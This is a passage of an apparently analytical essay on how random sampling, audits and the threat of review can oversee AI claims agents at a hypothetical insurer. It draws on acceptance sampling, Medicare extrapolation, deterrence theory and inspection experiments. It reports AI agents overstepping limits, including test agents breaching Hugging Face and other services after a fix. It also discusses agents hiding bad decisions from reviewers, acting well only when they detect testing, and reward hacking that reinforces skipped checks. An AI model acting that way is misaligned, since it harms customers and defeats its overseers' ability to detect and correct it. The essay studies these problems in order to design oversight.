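| Defective items in the batch | Chance that the batch passes | Average number of items inspected | Average share defective afterwards |
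|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 96% | 423 | 0.48% |
| 1% | 88% | 1,265 | 0.87% |
| 2% | 66% | 3,421 | 1.32% |
| 3% | 46% | 5,435 | 1.37% |
| 5% | 19% | 8,096 | 0.95% |
| 10% | 1.4% | 9,863 | 0.14% |

The plan wrongly rejects 12% of batches in which only 1% of items are defective, which makes extra work for the factory, and wrongly passes 19% of batches in which 5% are. But the last column never rises above about 1.4%, because the plan rejects most of the very bad batches and the full inspection then repairs them. The sample therefore affects the quality of the 9,940 items outside it, which an audit opinion can do only if somebody acts on it.

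This guarantee assumes that inspectors notice every defect in the items they check. Suppose they miss 61%, the rate for silent defects in *Looks Fine to Me*. A batch with 5% defective items would then pass 67% of the time instead of 19%. On average, about 4.4% of items would still be defective after inspection, instead of 0.95%.

The insurer could divide its million claims into 100 batches of 10,000, each covering about seven hours of decisions, and hold each batch's payments and refusals until reviewers had read 60 of its files. This would use all 6,000 of its monthly reviews. The ten reviewers could read each sample in a little over an hour, so most customers would wait a day or so longer. But if 1% of decisions were bad, about 12 batches would fail each month, and the insurer would need around 200 more reviewers to read them in full.

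A rejected batch is cheaper to deal with when AI agents made the decisions. Management could correct the agents' instructions, have them decide all 10,000 claims again and draw a new sample of 60. But it must first find and fix the cause of the errors. If it reran the batch without doing so and the agents still got 5% of decisions wrong, the batch would have a 47% chance of passing at least one of three samples.

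### Charging for claims that nobody reread

Medicare goes further by using a sample to determine what a healthcare provider owes. In *Chaves County Home Health Service, Inc. v. Sullivan*, Chief Judge Mikva (1991) describes how this worked for three home health providers. Private contractors had approved all the claims individually. The government later suspected it had overpaid, after an apparent tip about two of the providers and because the third claimed far more than similar providers. It took samples and applied the results to all the claims under review.

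| Provider | Claims under review | Claims in the sample | Amount initially demanded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chaves | over 1,000 | 200 | about $47,000 |
| Albuquerque | over 2,000 | 200 | about $138,000 |
| Bayonne | over 10,000 | 320 | over $1.5 million |

The providers objected that they couldn't appeal against a refusal if they didn't know which claims the government had refused. The appeals court rejected this. Mikva reasoned that the government had estimated the total overpayment without refusing any particular unsampled claim. The estimate created only a presumption, which a provider could rebut by disputing decisions in the sample, challenging the statistics, or showing that enough of its other claims were valid to make the estimate impossible. The three providers got their bills reduced by disputing sampled claims, though they never challenged the statistics.

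In the ruling, Mikva stressed that sampling had only supplemented the individual decisions on whether to pay, and wrote that replacing those decisions with samples would have violated the statute. He called the providers' argument on the statute "close" and relied on *Chevron* deference, a doctrine that required courts to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. The Supreme Court abandoned the doctrine in 2024 but said it was not reopening earlier cases decided under it.

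Medicare still extrapolates overpayments from samples. CMS's *Guidance Regarding the Use of Statistical Sampling for Overpayment Estimation*, in force since January 2019, tells contractors how to draw a representative sample that gives an unbiased estimate. *Extrapolation*, by the contractor Noridian, explains that a statistician must handle the method.

Extrapolation also multiplies a reviewer's mistakes. In Bayonne's case, each sampled claim stood for at least 31 claims. At the insurer, each would stand for 167, so a reviewer who wrongly classed a $900 payment as improper would raise the estimated overpayment by about $150,000. A right to challenge the sampled decisions is therefore worth a lot of money. The trade publication McKnight's reports that a Medicare contractor found more than 99% of the sampled claims from a company called Balko improper and calculated an overpayment of more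 than $857,000. Balko got that reduced by a quarter, to about $640,000.

The method works for Medicare because a single provider made all the claims. If the estimate is too harsh on some claims and too lenient on others, the differences mostly cancel out in the provider's bill. Mikva gives this as part of the reason courts accept sampling. The differences wouldn't cancel out for the insurer's customers, who usually have one claim each. Suppose the insurer refuses 100,000 claims in a month and estimates that 10,000 of the refusals were wrong. It could work out how much it owes in total, but not whom to pay. If it paid every refused customer a tenth of their claim, the wrongly refused customers would lose 90% of what it owed them, and most of the money would go to people with no right to it.

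### Choosing a response to a fault

Auditors have to consider the nature and cause of errors as well as their number. The PCAOB asks whether an error came from fraud, carelessness or a misunderstanding of instructions, because the answer affects what else might be wrong. The cause matters even more with AI agents, since a million decisions may depend on the same model and instructions.

Suppose the reviewers at Alder find 12 refusals with the same fault. In each one, the agent mistook the date a customer reported a theft for the date of the theft, and wrongly concluded that the policy had expired. Extrapolating from the sample gives about 2,000 such refusals in the month, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1,000 to 3,500. Management can respond in several ways and can combine them.

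| Response | What it achieves | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Repair the decisions found | The 12 customers get their money | Nearly 2,000 other refusals probably stand |
| Search for similar decisions | Alder finds more of the wronged customers | The fault must leave a trace that software can recognise |
| Roll back | Alder cancels every decision since the fault began | It cancels the good decisions too |
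| Change the agents | Later claims avoid the fault | Earlier refusals stand, and the change may bring new faults |
| Halt the agents | Nobody else suffers from the fault | About 33,000 claims a day join a queue |

Software could search for refused theft claims in which the two dates fall on different sides of the policy's end date. Management can test the search on the 12 known cases. If it finds all of them, Alder can be 95% confident that the search misses less than 22% of such refusals, but it could still miss more than 400 customers. The 95% confidence holds only if the programmers didn't use those 12 cases to design the search.

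Rolling back works best when an earlier state still exists, as with computer code, where a programmer can restore the previous version. It works less well for insurance. If Alder discovered the fault a week after it began, it would already have made about 233,000 decisions, fewer than 500 of them containing this mistake. Cancelling all the week's decisions would mean asking customers to return money they were entitled to and might already have spent. As in contingent delegation, reversing a decision is sometimes not worth the disruption.

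Alder can repair all its agents at once by changing one set of instructions or having the model's developer change the model. An insurer with 1,000 claims handlers would have to explain the two dates to each of them, and some would misunderstand or forget. Alder can also have the repaired agents decide last month's million claims again, much faster than retrained handlers could, and compare the answers. If 3,000 decisions changed, reviewers could read all of those files in half a month's working time.

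A bad repair also reaches every later decision, a risk Alder could reduce by trying the new instructions on a small share of claims first. Alder also needs to check that the repair worked. Rerunning the 12 known claims takes minutes, but it tests only the version of the fault that reviewers have already seen. To show with 95% confidence that the fault now affects fewer than 1 claim in 5,000, a tenth of the old rate, reviewers would have to check about 15,000 randomly chosen claims without finding it, which is two and a half months' work.

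A repair can fail quickly. According to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI responded to unauthorised activity by agents it was testing, believed it had fixed the problem by 6 July 2026 and resumed training. Two days later, the agents found another way to continue.

### How long a fault runs before anyone acts

Those agents then attacked Hugging Face, a company that runs a website where developers share AI models and data. Most of the dates in this table come from *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026).

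| Date in July 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11–13 | The attack reaches its height |
| 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 17 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to find out whether the attack affected its own data |
| 19 | An internal monitoring tool at OpenAI raises an alert |
| 20 | OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents were responsible |
| 21 | OpenAI announces this |

OpenAI had the power to stop its agents throughout, but didn't use it against the attack because the company didn't know about the attack until a week after its peak. OpenAI later admitted that earlier signals could have prompted a faster response. Hugging Face, the victim, noticed the attack first but didn't know who was responsible when it disclosed the attack, as The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports.

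This case shows how the right to stop an agent can be useless while a fault is in progress. It isn't evidence about random sampling, because a monitoring tool, not a sampled review, raised the alert. OpenAI was also testing the agents without the safeguards it uses for public products.

Both companies then used several of the responses open to Alder. OpenAI deactivated the research model involved and restricted access to it, according to Malwarebytes' *OpenAI explains how its AI agent breached Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI also looked for similar acts and disclosed that the agents had entered accounts at four other services, as eSecurity Planet's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* (2026) reported on 30 July. Hugging Face rebuilt the affected machines and cancelled the exposed passwords and access keys, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026).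 Such measures can make a system safe again, but they can't take back information an intruder has already seen.

The harm that builds up before a repair depends on how quickly people act:

bad decisions before the repair = decisions per day × share affected × (days to detect + days to repair)

At Alder, the confusion over dates affects 1 claim in 500, or about 67 a day. The reviewers read 200 claims a day, so they see one of these refusals every two and a half days on average. If they recognise the pattern at the third one, detection takes seven and a half days. If the repair takes another five, the agents will have wrongly refused about 830 customers. Doubling the number of reviewers would reduce this to about 580, while completing the repair in one day would reduce it to about 570 without extra reviewers.

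Even a fast repair comes too late when a decision can't be undone, such as a refusal to pay for an emergency operation. For these decisions, reviewers could apply the PCAOB's rule for auditors, which is to examine individually any item for which they can't justify accepting sampling risk, and to sample only from the rest. Suppose Alder identified 3,000 claims a month in which a wrongful refusal would cause permanent harm. Reviewing each of them before the decision took effect would use half the reviewers' time. Reviewers could use the remaining 3,000 random reviews to measure an error rate of 1% among the other claims to within about 0.36 percentage points, compared with 0.25 before.

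## Whether the chance of review changes unreviewed decisions

Holding a claim for review before the decision takes effect protects the customer who made it. The prospect of a later review might also protect customers whose claims nobody opens, through deterrence. Drivers slow down at a speed camera that is usually off because they can't tell when it is on. Similarly, reviewers who read 0.6% of claims could influence decisions on the rest.

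### How large the loss has to be

In 1968 the economist Gary Becker set out to find the best policy against crime. Becker (1968), in *Crime and punishment*, treats three things as choices for the public: how much to spend on police and courts (which affects the chance of conviction), how severely to punish, and what form the punishment takes. According to FindLaw, a legal reference site, a person in this theory commits an offence if its expected utility is positive. If the offence brings a gain G, and detection has probability p and brings a loss L, the expected result is

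G − pL

Review therefore deters when pL is greater than G, or when the loss is more than 1/p times the gain.

Suppose a human claims handler at the insurer could earn $500 by approving a friend's false claim. Reviewers read 0.6% of claims, so for the expected loss to outweigh the gain, the loss from being caught has to exceed 167 times the gain, or about $83,000. If reviewers miss 30% of the bad decisions they read, the chance of detection falls to 0.42%, and the threshold rises to 238 times the gain, or about $119,000. At the 61% miss rate from *Looks Fine to Me*, the multiple is 427.

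These multiples are sometimes achievable. A handler who skips a five-minute check saves about $3 worth of time, and the prospect of losing a $600 bonus would be enough to prevent that. But deterring a handler who could steal $50,000 would require a potential loss of more than $8 million, which is more than most people have.

### Why some violation persists

The deterrence condition treats the chance of review as fixed, but the overseer chooses it and may change it when people's behaviour changes. Game theorists study this with an inspection game. In the version below, properly checking a claim takes the handler $10 worth of effort. If the handler skips the check and nobody notices, the insurer loses $40 on average. A review costs the insurer $8, always reveals a skipped check and prevents the $40 loss. A handler who is caught saves the $10 of effort but suffers a $100 loss of standing, for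 a net result of −$90.

| | Handler checks | Handler skips |
|---|---|---|
| **Insurer reviews** | Insurer −$8, handler $0 | Insurer −$8, handler −$90 |
| **Insurer doesn't review** | Insurer $0, handler $0 | Insurer −$40, handler +$10 |

If the handler always checks, the insurer saves money by not reviewing. Once the insurer stops reviewing, the handler starts skipping checks, so the insurer reviews again and the handler goes back to checking. The only stable outcome is a mixed equilibrium, in which each acts at random with probabilities that leave the other nothing to gain by changing.

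If the insurer reviews with probability r, skipping the check earns the handler 10 − 100r on average. Checking earns zero, so the two choices pay the same when r is 10%. If the handler skips with probability q, not reviewing costs the insurer 40q on average, which equals the $8 cost of a review when q is 20%. The handler therefore skips the check on a fifth of all claims.

A heavier penalty doesn't change the share of checks the handler skips, because that share depends only on the insurer's costs. If being caught cost the handler $1,000, the insurer could cut its reviews to 1% of claims, but the handler would still skip 20% of checks. Reducing the cost of a review to $4 would lower that share to 10%.

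The insurer can do better by committing in advance to a review rate slightly above 10%. If the handler believes the commitment, the handler always checks. The insurer then spends about 80 cents a claim on reviews, compared with $8 a claim for reviews and losses together in the mixed equilibrium. The commitment is hard to keep because the reviews find nothing, and a manager short of money will want to cancel them. It is easier to keep if a computer draws the sample automatically.

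With a $100 penalty, an insurer would need to review 10% of claims to deter its handler from skipping checks. If it can review only 0.6%, the handler gains $9.40 on average from each skipped check and so skips every one. At that review rate, the penalty would have to exceed $1,667 to prevent this.

### A court that reviews almost nothing

The US Supreme Court reviews a much smaller share of decisions than the insurer does. It hears about 0.02% of the cases filed in federal courts (Carrubba and Clark, 2012, *Rule Creation in a Political Hierarchy*). *Reviewing fast or slow* (Hirsch, Kastellec and Taboni, 2025) reports that it hears fewer than 70 cases a term, out of thousands of petitions. The Court can't dismiss, demote or cut the pay of a judge who ignores its rulings. Yet researchers have generally found widespread compliance by lower courts (Kastellec, 2017, *The Judicial Hierarchy*).

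*Strategic Auditing in a Political Hierarchy* (Cameron, Segal and Songer, 2000) explains how a higher court can enforce its views by choosing which cases to review. In its model, a court must decide whether to admit evidence from a police search or exclude it because the search was too intrusive. Each court has its own threshold for how intrusive a search can be. In the main version, the higher court is more conservative and tolerates more intrusive searches than the lower court does. The two courts disagree only about searches that fall between their thresholds.

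The lower court knows all the facts. The higher court sees only the lower court's decision and some public facts, such as whether the police searched a car or a home. It can learn the rest by reviewing the case, but it loses k by doing so. After review, it can reverse the decision. Each court loses 1 if it considers the final outcome wrong. If the higher court reverses the decision, the lower court loses a further ε (epsilon), which represents embarrassment among colleagues.

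In a disputed case, a lower court that follows the higher court's rule loses 1. If it follows its own rule, it loses 1 + ε when the higher court reviews the case and nothing otherwise. It therefore complies when the chance of review, r, satisfies

r > 1 ÷ (1 + ε)

This is the deterrence condition with a gain of 1 and a loss of 1 + ε. If ε is ½, the chance of review must exceed two-thirds. As ε approaches zero, the higher court has to review every suspicious case. With a 0.6% chance of review, the lower court would comply only if it minded the embarrassment of a reversal about 166 times as much as a wrong result.

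In equilibrium, the higher court concentrates its reviews where defiance is likely. It never reviews a case in which the lower court admitted the evidence, because the lower court is more liberal and any search it accepts would also be acceptable to the higher court. When the lower court excludes evidence, the higher court looks at the public facts. If they suggest a very intrusive search, the exclusion is probably right and a review isn't worth the effort. Otherwise the higher court reviews with probability 1 ÷ (1 + ε).

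The lower court defies the higher court just often enough that a suspicious exclusion is wrong with probability k. The higher court then gains nothing on average by reviewing more or fewer suspicious exclusions. Some defiance persists for the same reason as in the inspection game.

Cameron and colleagues give an example in which k and ε are both ½, the lower court's threshold is 0 and the higher court's is 1. A search's true intrusiveness differs from what the public facts suggest because of private facts, whose effect is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Suppose the public facts put a search at 0.2 and its true intrusiveness lies between the two thresholds, where the courts disagree. The lower court complies 42% of the time and excludes the evidence the other 58%. The higher court reviews and reverses two-thirds of those exclusions, so about 19% of such cases end against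 the higher court's wishes.

Cameron and colleagues tested the model on 273 search cases appealed to the Supreme Court between 1972 and 1986, when the Court was conservative on searches.

| Lower court's decision | Estimated chance of review |
|---|---|
| Admitted the evidence | Near zero, rising to about 15% for the most intrusive searches |
| Excluded it, liberal judge | About 50% |
| Excluded it, more conservative judge, less intrusive search | About 50% |
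| Excluded it, more conservative judge, more intrusive search | About 18% |

The Court took about 7% of all search cases appealed to it in those years, so a suspicious decision was about seven times as likely to be reviewed as an average one. The contrast between admitted and excluded evidence is clear in the data. The drop from 50% to 18% is less certain because it is not statistically significant by the usual standard.

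However, the test mainly shows which cases the Court reviewed, and doesn't show that judges decided the other cases differently because they feared review.

### How far the threat of reversal goes

Judges may comply for reasons other than fear of reversal. *Fear of Reversal as an Explanation of Lower Court Compliance* lists three kinds of explanation: the threat of reversal, the reactions of other people such as fellow judges and lawyers, and the belief that compliance is good in itself. Its findings suggest that compliance depends on more than supervisors and the threat of sanctions. Masood and Bowie (2023) found in *Hierarchical Interactions and Compliance in Comparative Courts* that legal factors had a consistent effect on lower courts' compliance across judicial systems, as one would expect if many judges follow precedent because they regard it as their job.

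Lower courts also do not always comply with the Supreme Court. In 1978 the Court allowed universities to consider race in admissions in some circumstances. Westerland recounts that a federal appeals court still ruled in 1996 that the University of Texas law school could not use race to achieve a diverse student body. Dissenting judges on that court accused their colleagues of defying the Supreme Court, which did not reconsider the question until 2003.

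In *Certiorari and Compliance in the Judicial Hierarchy*, Lax (2003) uses a formal model to show that the Supreme Court's freedom to choose its cases "only goes so far" in securing lower courts' compliance. The Rule of Four, under which four of the nine justices can decide to hear a case, increases compliance, plausibly because four votes are easier to find than five, which makes the threat of review more credible. Lax also finds that justices can gain compliance by concealing their true preferences. An insurer's claims handlers might likewise take more care if they didn't know that management reverses only overpayments above $60.

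Subordinates can respond to the threat of review without complying. Carrubba and Clark model a lower court that also writes the legal rule behind its decision. According to Kastellec, such a court can sometimes avoid review by writing a rule closer to the higher court's, while still deciding the case its own way. Trial judges can also present the facts selectively, since appeals courts generally review their legal conclusions and not their findings of fact.

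A subordinate can also make its decisions more time-consuming to review. Cameron and colleagues predict that the Supreme Court will largely abandon technical fields that don't interest it, and note that it now rarely hears shipping cases, once a substantial part of its work. *Gaming Certiorari* argues that lower courts can exploit the Court's limited capacity. An overworked reviewer would have the same reason to pass over a claims file that takes an hour to understand and pick another.

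Hasty review can also deter good decisions. Hirsch and colleagues study summary reversal, in which the Supreme Court overturns a decision without full written and oral argument. In their model, summary reversal reduces defiance but can also make a lower court that shares the higher court's views "pander", giving the ruling the higher court would expect even when the facts support the opposite one, because it fears reversal by judges who haven't studied those facts. The higher court can end up worse off, and heavier sanctions can increase the pandering. A claims handler who expects a 4.3-second review might similarly refuse a valid claim because it looks odd.

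Evidence from courts suggests that an overseer that reads only 1 in 5,000 decisions can still influence the ones it never reads. The Supreme Court has this influence because the judges it oversees dislike reversal and mostly accept its right to set the law, and because losing parties bring it the cases, not because of how many it reviews. In *A Model of Hierarchical Judicial Auditing*, Talley analyses how formal and real authority divide between a higher and a lower court. In the model, the division depends on the resources review takes, the difference in the courts' views, and the lower court's measurement errors.

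Random review can also work in theory. Kastellec describes a model by McNollgast (the joint pen name of three scholars) in which a supreme court announces a range of acceptable decisions, audits some at random and reverses those outside the range. He notes that the model depends on very strong assumptions, including that lower courts dislike reversal. An insurer can't assume the same of its AI agents.

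### What an AI agent stands to lose

The chance of review deters only a decision-maker that would otherwise gain something from a bad decision. Kastellec distinguishes theories in which judges make honest mistakes from theories in which they deliberately apply their own rule. An agent that misreads a blurred receipt has made a mistake, and the threat of review won't improve its reading. A person might respond by looking harder, but if effort is no burden to an agent, as Athey and colleagues assume, it had no reason to hold back effort in the first place.

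Some bad decisions do serve an aim. If training has led an agent to settle as many claims as it can, skipping a check helps it settle more, and losing its permission to settle claims would stop it from settling any. The insurer could also withdraw the agent or have its developer retrain it. Whether these count as losses to the agent depends on what it pursues. If it aims only to finish the current claim, a change made next month doesn't affect that aim.

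The timing of review weakens the threat further. An agent may start each claim with no memory of earlier ones and finish long before a reviewer opens the file, so the consequences fall on later runs or on a later version of the model. Review would then deter the agent only if it cared what happened to those runs or that version, knew roughly how likely review was, and took that likelihood into account. Management can state the review rate in the agent's instructions, but the agent may not respond to it.

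An agent that did care about retraining or withdrawal would have a reason to avoid bad decisions, but also a reason to hide them, perhaps by describing a doubtful receipt as clear in the file the reviewer reads. The insurer might reasonably prefer an agent that doesn't mind correction, even though threats have no effect on it.

The loss often falls on the company that uses the agents. A regulator can fine the insurer, customers can sue it, and the developer can lose a contract. The people who run these organisations weigh such losses, so deterrence can work on them even if it does not work on the agents.

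A company can also be easier to deter than a single employee, because one instruction affects many decisions. Suppose the insurer instructs its agents to refuse 2,000 valid claims of $500 each in a month, which saves it $1 million. A regulator reads 1,000 of the month's million claims at random. An employee who gained $500 by wrongly refusing one claim would have a 1-in-1,000 chance of being caught, so a penalty would have to exceed $500,000 to deter them. The regulator has an 86% chance of reading at least one of the company's 2,000 refusals. If one is enough to expose the instruction, a fine of about $1.16 million would be enough to offset the saving on average.

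The insurer's own reviewers have a similar advantage. If a habit leads the agents to decide 500 claims badly each month, there is a 95% chance that at least one of those claims will appear in the sample of 6,000, although each claim has only a 0.6% chance. An agent that considered all those claims together would expect reviewers to come across its habit, even though any one decision would almost certainly go unreviewed.

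A fine affects unreviewed claims only if the company then changes its agents. It might instead hire more lawyers, or it might not know how to fix the fault.

### Training on the reviewed sample

Training can change unreviewed decisions even if the chance of review does not deter the agent. Reviewers mark 6,000 decisions as good or bad, and the developer adjusts the model to make decisions like the good ones more often. The same model decides the claims nobody reads, so the adjustment can affect those too. This effect depends on the number of useful examples and hardly at all on the share of claims reviewed.

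The model has to generalise correctly from those examples. The 12 refusals in which Alder's agents confused two dates may be enough to teach it something, but a month's sample would probably include no example of an error as rare as five in a million claims. The threat of severe punishment might deter a person from making a rare and terrible kind of decision that no reviewer had seen, but training on the sample can prevent one only if the model applies a lesson from other cases.

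Reviewers' mistakes also affect the training. In the earlier example, reviewers miss 30% of the 60 bad decisions and wrongly reject 1% of the good ones. A developer using those reviews would train the model to imitate the 18 bad decisions that reviewers passed and to avoid the rejected decisions, more than half of which were good.

The deterrence condition can reappear inside the training. In reinforcement learning, software scores a model's actions and adjusts the model so that those with high scores become more likely. Suppose the developer gives the agent one extra point whenever it saves time by skipping a check, and deducts L points whenever a reviewer catches a skipped check. With coverage of 0.6%, the shortcut earns on average

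1 − 0.006L

Training will strengthen the shortcut unless L is greater than 167, or 238 if reviewers miss 30% of the skipped checks. This can happen even if the agent doesn't know about the reviews or fear them.

A developer can deduct 300 points far more easily than an employer can fine someone 300 times what they gained. But a single mistaken rejection would then cancel the reward for speed on 300 claims, and large, rare penalties can make training erratic. A simpler remedy is to train only on reviewed claims, or to stop rewarding speed on unreviewed ones.

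### Decisions that reveal they will be reviewed

Deterrence also requires that the decision-maker can't tell in advance which decisions people will review. Suppose an agent can sort claims into two equal groups, one with a 1.1% chance of review and the other with a 0.1% chance. The average is still 0.6%, but to deter a bad decision in the second group, the loss has to be 1,000 times the gain. If reviewers never open claims under $1,000, no penalty can deter bad decisions on those claims.

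Training has a similar weakness. If every reviewed claim comes from a trial period that uses its own form, the model may learn to be careful only when it sees that form. It can learn this without any intention to deceive, unlike Volkswagen's engineers, who deliberately programmed cars to detect emissions tests. AI models released in 2025 and 2026 sometimes recognise that they are being tested, so an insurer that judges its agents by invented claims can't assume that they treat real ones the same way.

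The best protection is to draw the sample after the agents have made their decisions, so that the files they work from can't show which decisions will be reviewed. The insurer also has to avoid patterns that make errors less likely to be caught in some decisions than in others, such as reviewing only on weekdays or only in the week after an update.

Management could test whether the prospect of review affects its agents. It could tell them on 3,000 randomly chosen claims that a person will read the file, say nothing on another 3,000, and have reviewers read all 6,000 without knowing which ones were announced. With about 1% of decisions bad, the difference between the groups would have a margin of error of about half a percentage point, so one month's test would reveal only a large effect. If the agents did better on the announced claims, management would know that they respond to the prospect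 of review, but also that they had been less careful with claims they didn't expect anyone to read.

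## The record of regulatory inspection

An experiment could tell AI agents about review on some claims and not on others. Researchers have run similar experiments on people and firms, randomly choosing who received an inspection, an audit or a warning. The groups were therefore much alike beforehand, so any later difference between them probably came from the inspection, audit or warning.

### Being inspected and expecting to be

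California's workplace safety regulator has chosen some workplaces at random for inspection. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these with 409 similar, eligible workplaces that the regulator had not picked. Levine (2012) told a congressional committee that the inspected firms had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower workers' compensation costs. The researchers detected no harm to sales, credit ratings, jobs, wages or the firms' survival.

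An employer might respond to an inspection by hiding injuries instead of preventing them. It would presumably hide minor injuries first, which would raise the average cost of those it still reported. In California, injury costs fell more than injuries did, so the average cost per injury fell by about a fifth. Concealment is therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect, although both estimates have a margin of error.

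The comparison can't show whether inspections influence workplaces that nobody visits. Both groups had faced the same chance of a random inspection, so if that chance made employers more careful, the difference between the groups wouldn't reveal it. But the visits did affect work that no inspector saw, because an inspector sees a workplace for a few hours and the injuries fell over a much longer period. This is more like Alder changing its agents' instructions than a reviewer reversing one refusal.

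In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) tested what people do when they know an audit is coming. He studied 608 villages in Java, Indonesia, each about to surface a road with public money, typically about $8,800. Before building began, randomly chosen villages learned that government auditors would definitely audit their project. The other villages faced the usual audit chance of about 4%.

To measure theft, engineers dug samples out of each finished road and estimated how much sand, rock and gravel it contained. Surveyors asked suppliers about prices and workers about wages. Olken then compared the estimated cost with what the village claimed to have spent. Some material is always lost during construction, so his team built four short test roads to measure how much.

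In villages with the usual chance of an audit, 27.7% of the reported spending on the road was missing, compared with 19.2% in villages where an audit was certain. One statistical adjustment shrinks this difference from 8.5 to 4.8 percentage points, which could be due to chance. When Olken included smaller works such as culverts, all his methods gave a reduction of about 9 points. Villages that auditors visited during construction did no better than those they visited only after Olken had taken his measurements, which suggests that the threat of an audit made the difference, rather than any correction by the auditors.

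The auditors rarely caught anyone stealing. They reported a problem in 90% of villages, but it was mostly a breach of procedure, such as missing receipts or improper tendering. Prosecutions of village officials were rare. However, the auditors read their findings aloud at an open village meeting, and a village head could lose the next election. Where the head faced re-election within two years, Olken estimates that the certainty of an audit cut missing spending to about 6%. The elections were not randomly assigned, so other differences between the villages may explain part of this result.

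Some officials may also have replaced theft with favouritism. The auditors didn't check who got the paid jobs. Relatives of a project's head were 14 percentage points more likely to work on it in audited villages than in others, when only about 30% of households had anyone working on the road. Olken finds the evidence more consistent with corruption than with relatives being more reliable workers. Similarly, an insurer whose reviewers check only payout amounts could train its agents to get the amounts right and learn nothing about whom they refuse.

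Olken's road study provides limited evidence about unreviewed decisions. He checked whether unaudited villages lost less money if they were closer to audited ones, and found no effect. He also tested a rise in the chance of an audit from 4% to 100%, far from the insurer's 0.6%. If the effect were proportional to that chance, going from no audits to 0.6% would reduce missing spending by only 0.05 percentage points. The effect may not be proportional, and the study can't determine whether it is.

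*Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) provides better evidence on people who have not yet been checked. The study used a representative sample of over 40,000 Danish income tax filers. The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half and deliberately did not audit the rest. The following year, it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both halves. Kleven and colleagues found that the letters affected self-reported income, and that the effect was larger when the letter stated a higher chance of an audit.

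People can therefore respond to the prospect of review alone, as the deterrence condition predicts. But a letter that names the recipient and gives a probability of audit is an unusually strong reminder, and a taxpayer who only knows that audits sometimes happen may respond less.

### Facts that somebody else reports

Danish employers report their staff's wages to the tax authority, so most taxpayers know that it can compare their returns with another source. *Unwilling or unable to cheat?*, the working-paper version of the study, gives an evasion rate of 0.3% for income that a third party reports and 37% for income that only the taxpayer reports. Third parties report 95% of all income. Combining these figures gives an overall evasion rate of

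0.95 × 0.3% + 0.05 × 37% ≈ 2.1%

Nearly 90% of that evasion comes from the 5% of income that no third party reports. NBER's *Evidence from a Tax Audit Experiment in Denmark*, a summary for general readers, attributes the country's low evasion more to third-party reporting than to moral reluctance to cheat.

The experiment randomised audits and letters, but not who reported the income. Self-employed people may differ from employees in other ways, and some may have chosen their work partly because the income is easier to conceal. Still, such differences alone are unlikely to explain a gap of more than a hundredfold. The true gap may be larger, since auditors can easily miss cash payments that left no record.

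Third-party reports also let a computer compare every return with what employers reported, so low coverage by human auditors matters much less for that income.

The road projects in Java fit this pattern. Even in villages where an audit was not certain, the prices in the accounts were almost exactly right, and all the missing money came from overstated quantities. As Olken notes, a monitor can easily verify the price of gravel, but finding out how much went into a road is much harder.

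He also tried to get villagers to monitor the projects. In some villages, his team distributed hundreds of invitations to the meetings where officials accounted for the money. Attendance rose by about 40%, but the total amount missing didn't measurably change. Less money disappeared from wages, but just as much disappeared from materials. Villagers had a strong reason to check their own pay, but each could leave checking the materials to others. An insurer's customers are in a similar position, because they will notice if their own claim is refused but have no reason to look for overpayments to strangers.

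### Random visits and chosen ones

In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) tested whether more inspections work better, working with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. According to an account of the same title by J-PAL, a research centre that specialises in such experiments, 960 highly polluting plants were split into a treatment group of 481 and a comparison group of 479. Each treated plant received an inspection in the first quarter of the year and had a 66% chance of another in each later quarter, or about three a year on average. This more than doubled the number of inspections, and the regulator couldn't choose which of the treated plants received the extra ones.

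The plants given extra inspections complied only slightly more often. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to the extra inspections being assigned at random, because random inspections found fewer extreme violators than those the regulator chose. When the regulator chose, half the plants received fewer than one inspection a year, while those it expected to be dirtiest might receive ten.

Finding the extreme cases mattered so much partly because they were much more likely to bring severe penalties. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) studied the same regulator's records in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. When an inspection found pollution at up to 1.5 times the limit, the regulator threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities less than 10% of the time. Above ten times the limit, it did so more than 70% of the time. So a random visit to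 a plant slightly over the limit usually led to little more than a letter or a citation.

Duflo and colleagues then built a model of how the regulator chose its targets and used the experiment to estimate it. In their simulations, inspections that the regulator assigned cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. That figure depends on the model, because nobody ran an experiment that randomly varied whether the regulator could choose its targets. The experiment did directly measure the effect of the extra inspections, which was weak.

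The regulator also knew little about which plants were dirty, and Duflo and colleagues conclude that better monitoring would reduce emissions further. Regulators elsewhere have more information. Arnold Ventures' *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections* describes a US federal programme that sends inspectors to workplaces with injury rates two to four times the national average.

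Random inspection still has a use. The random visits in Gujarat let the researchers judge how well the regulator chose its targets, and an insurer needs some random reviews for the same reason.

### Auditors whom the polluters paid

Gujarat also required its dirtier plants to submit a yearly audit by a private firm, which the plant chose and paid. Under the rules, auditors who filed false reports could lose their licences, and plants that filed none could lose their water and electricity. But the regulator considered the reports too unreliable to use, and its review of them was mostly a formality, close to a ritual in Power's sense.

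Duflo and colleagues measured how false the reports were by sending independent engineers to repeat the readings soon after the auditors' visits. Overall, 29% of the auditors' readings wrongly showed a plant within the limit. For airborne particles, auditors reported 93% of plants within the limit, most of them just below it, while the engineers found 59% of plants above it.

The price of the audits alone could have raised suspicion. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, though a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors evidently skipped at least some measurements. The same check works for reviewers of AI decisions. At $40 an hour, 4.3 seconds of attention costs about 5 cents, so an insurer paying 5 cents per review isn't getting twelve-minute readings.

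The experiment covered 473 plants, and chance assigned about half of them to a new system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the cost of measuring.
- Independent engineers rechecked a random 20% of the readings without notice.
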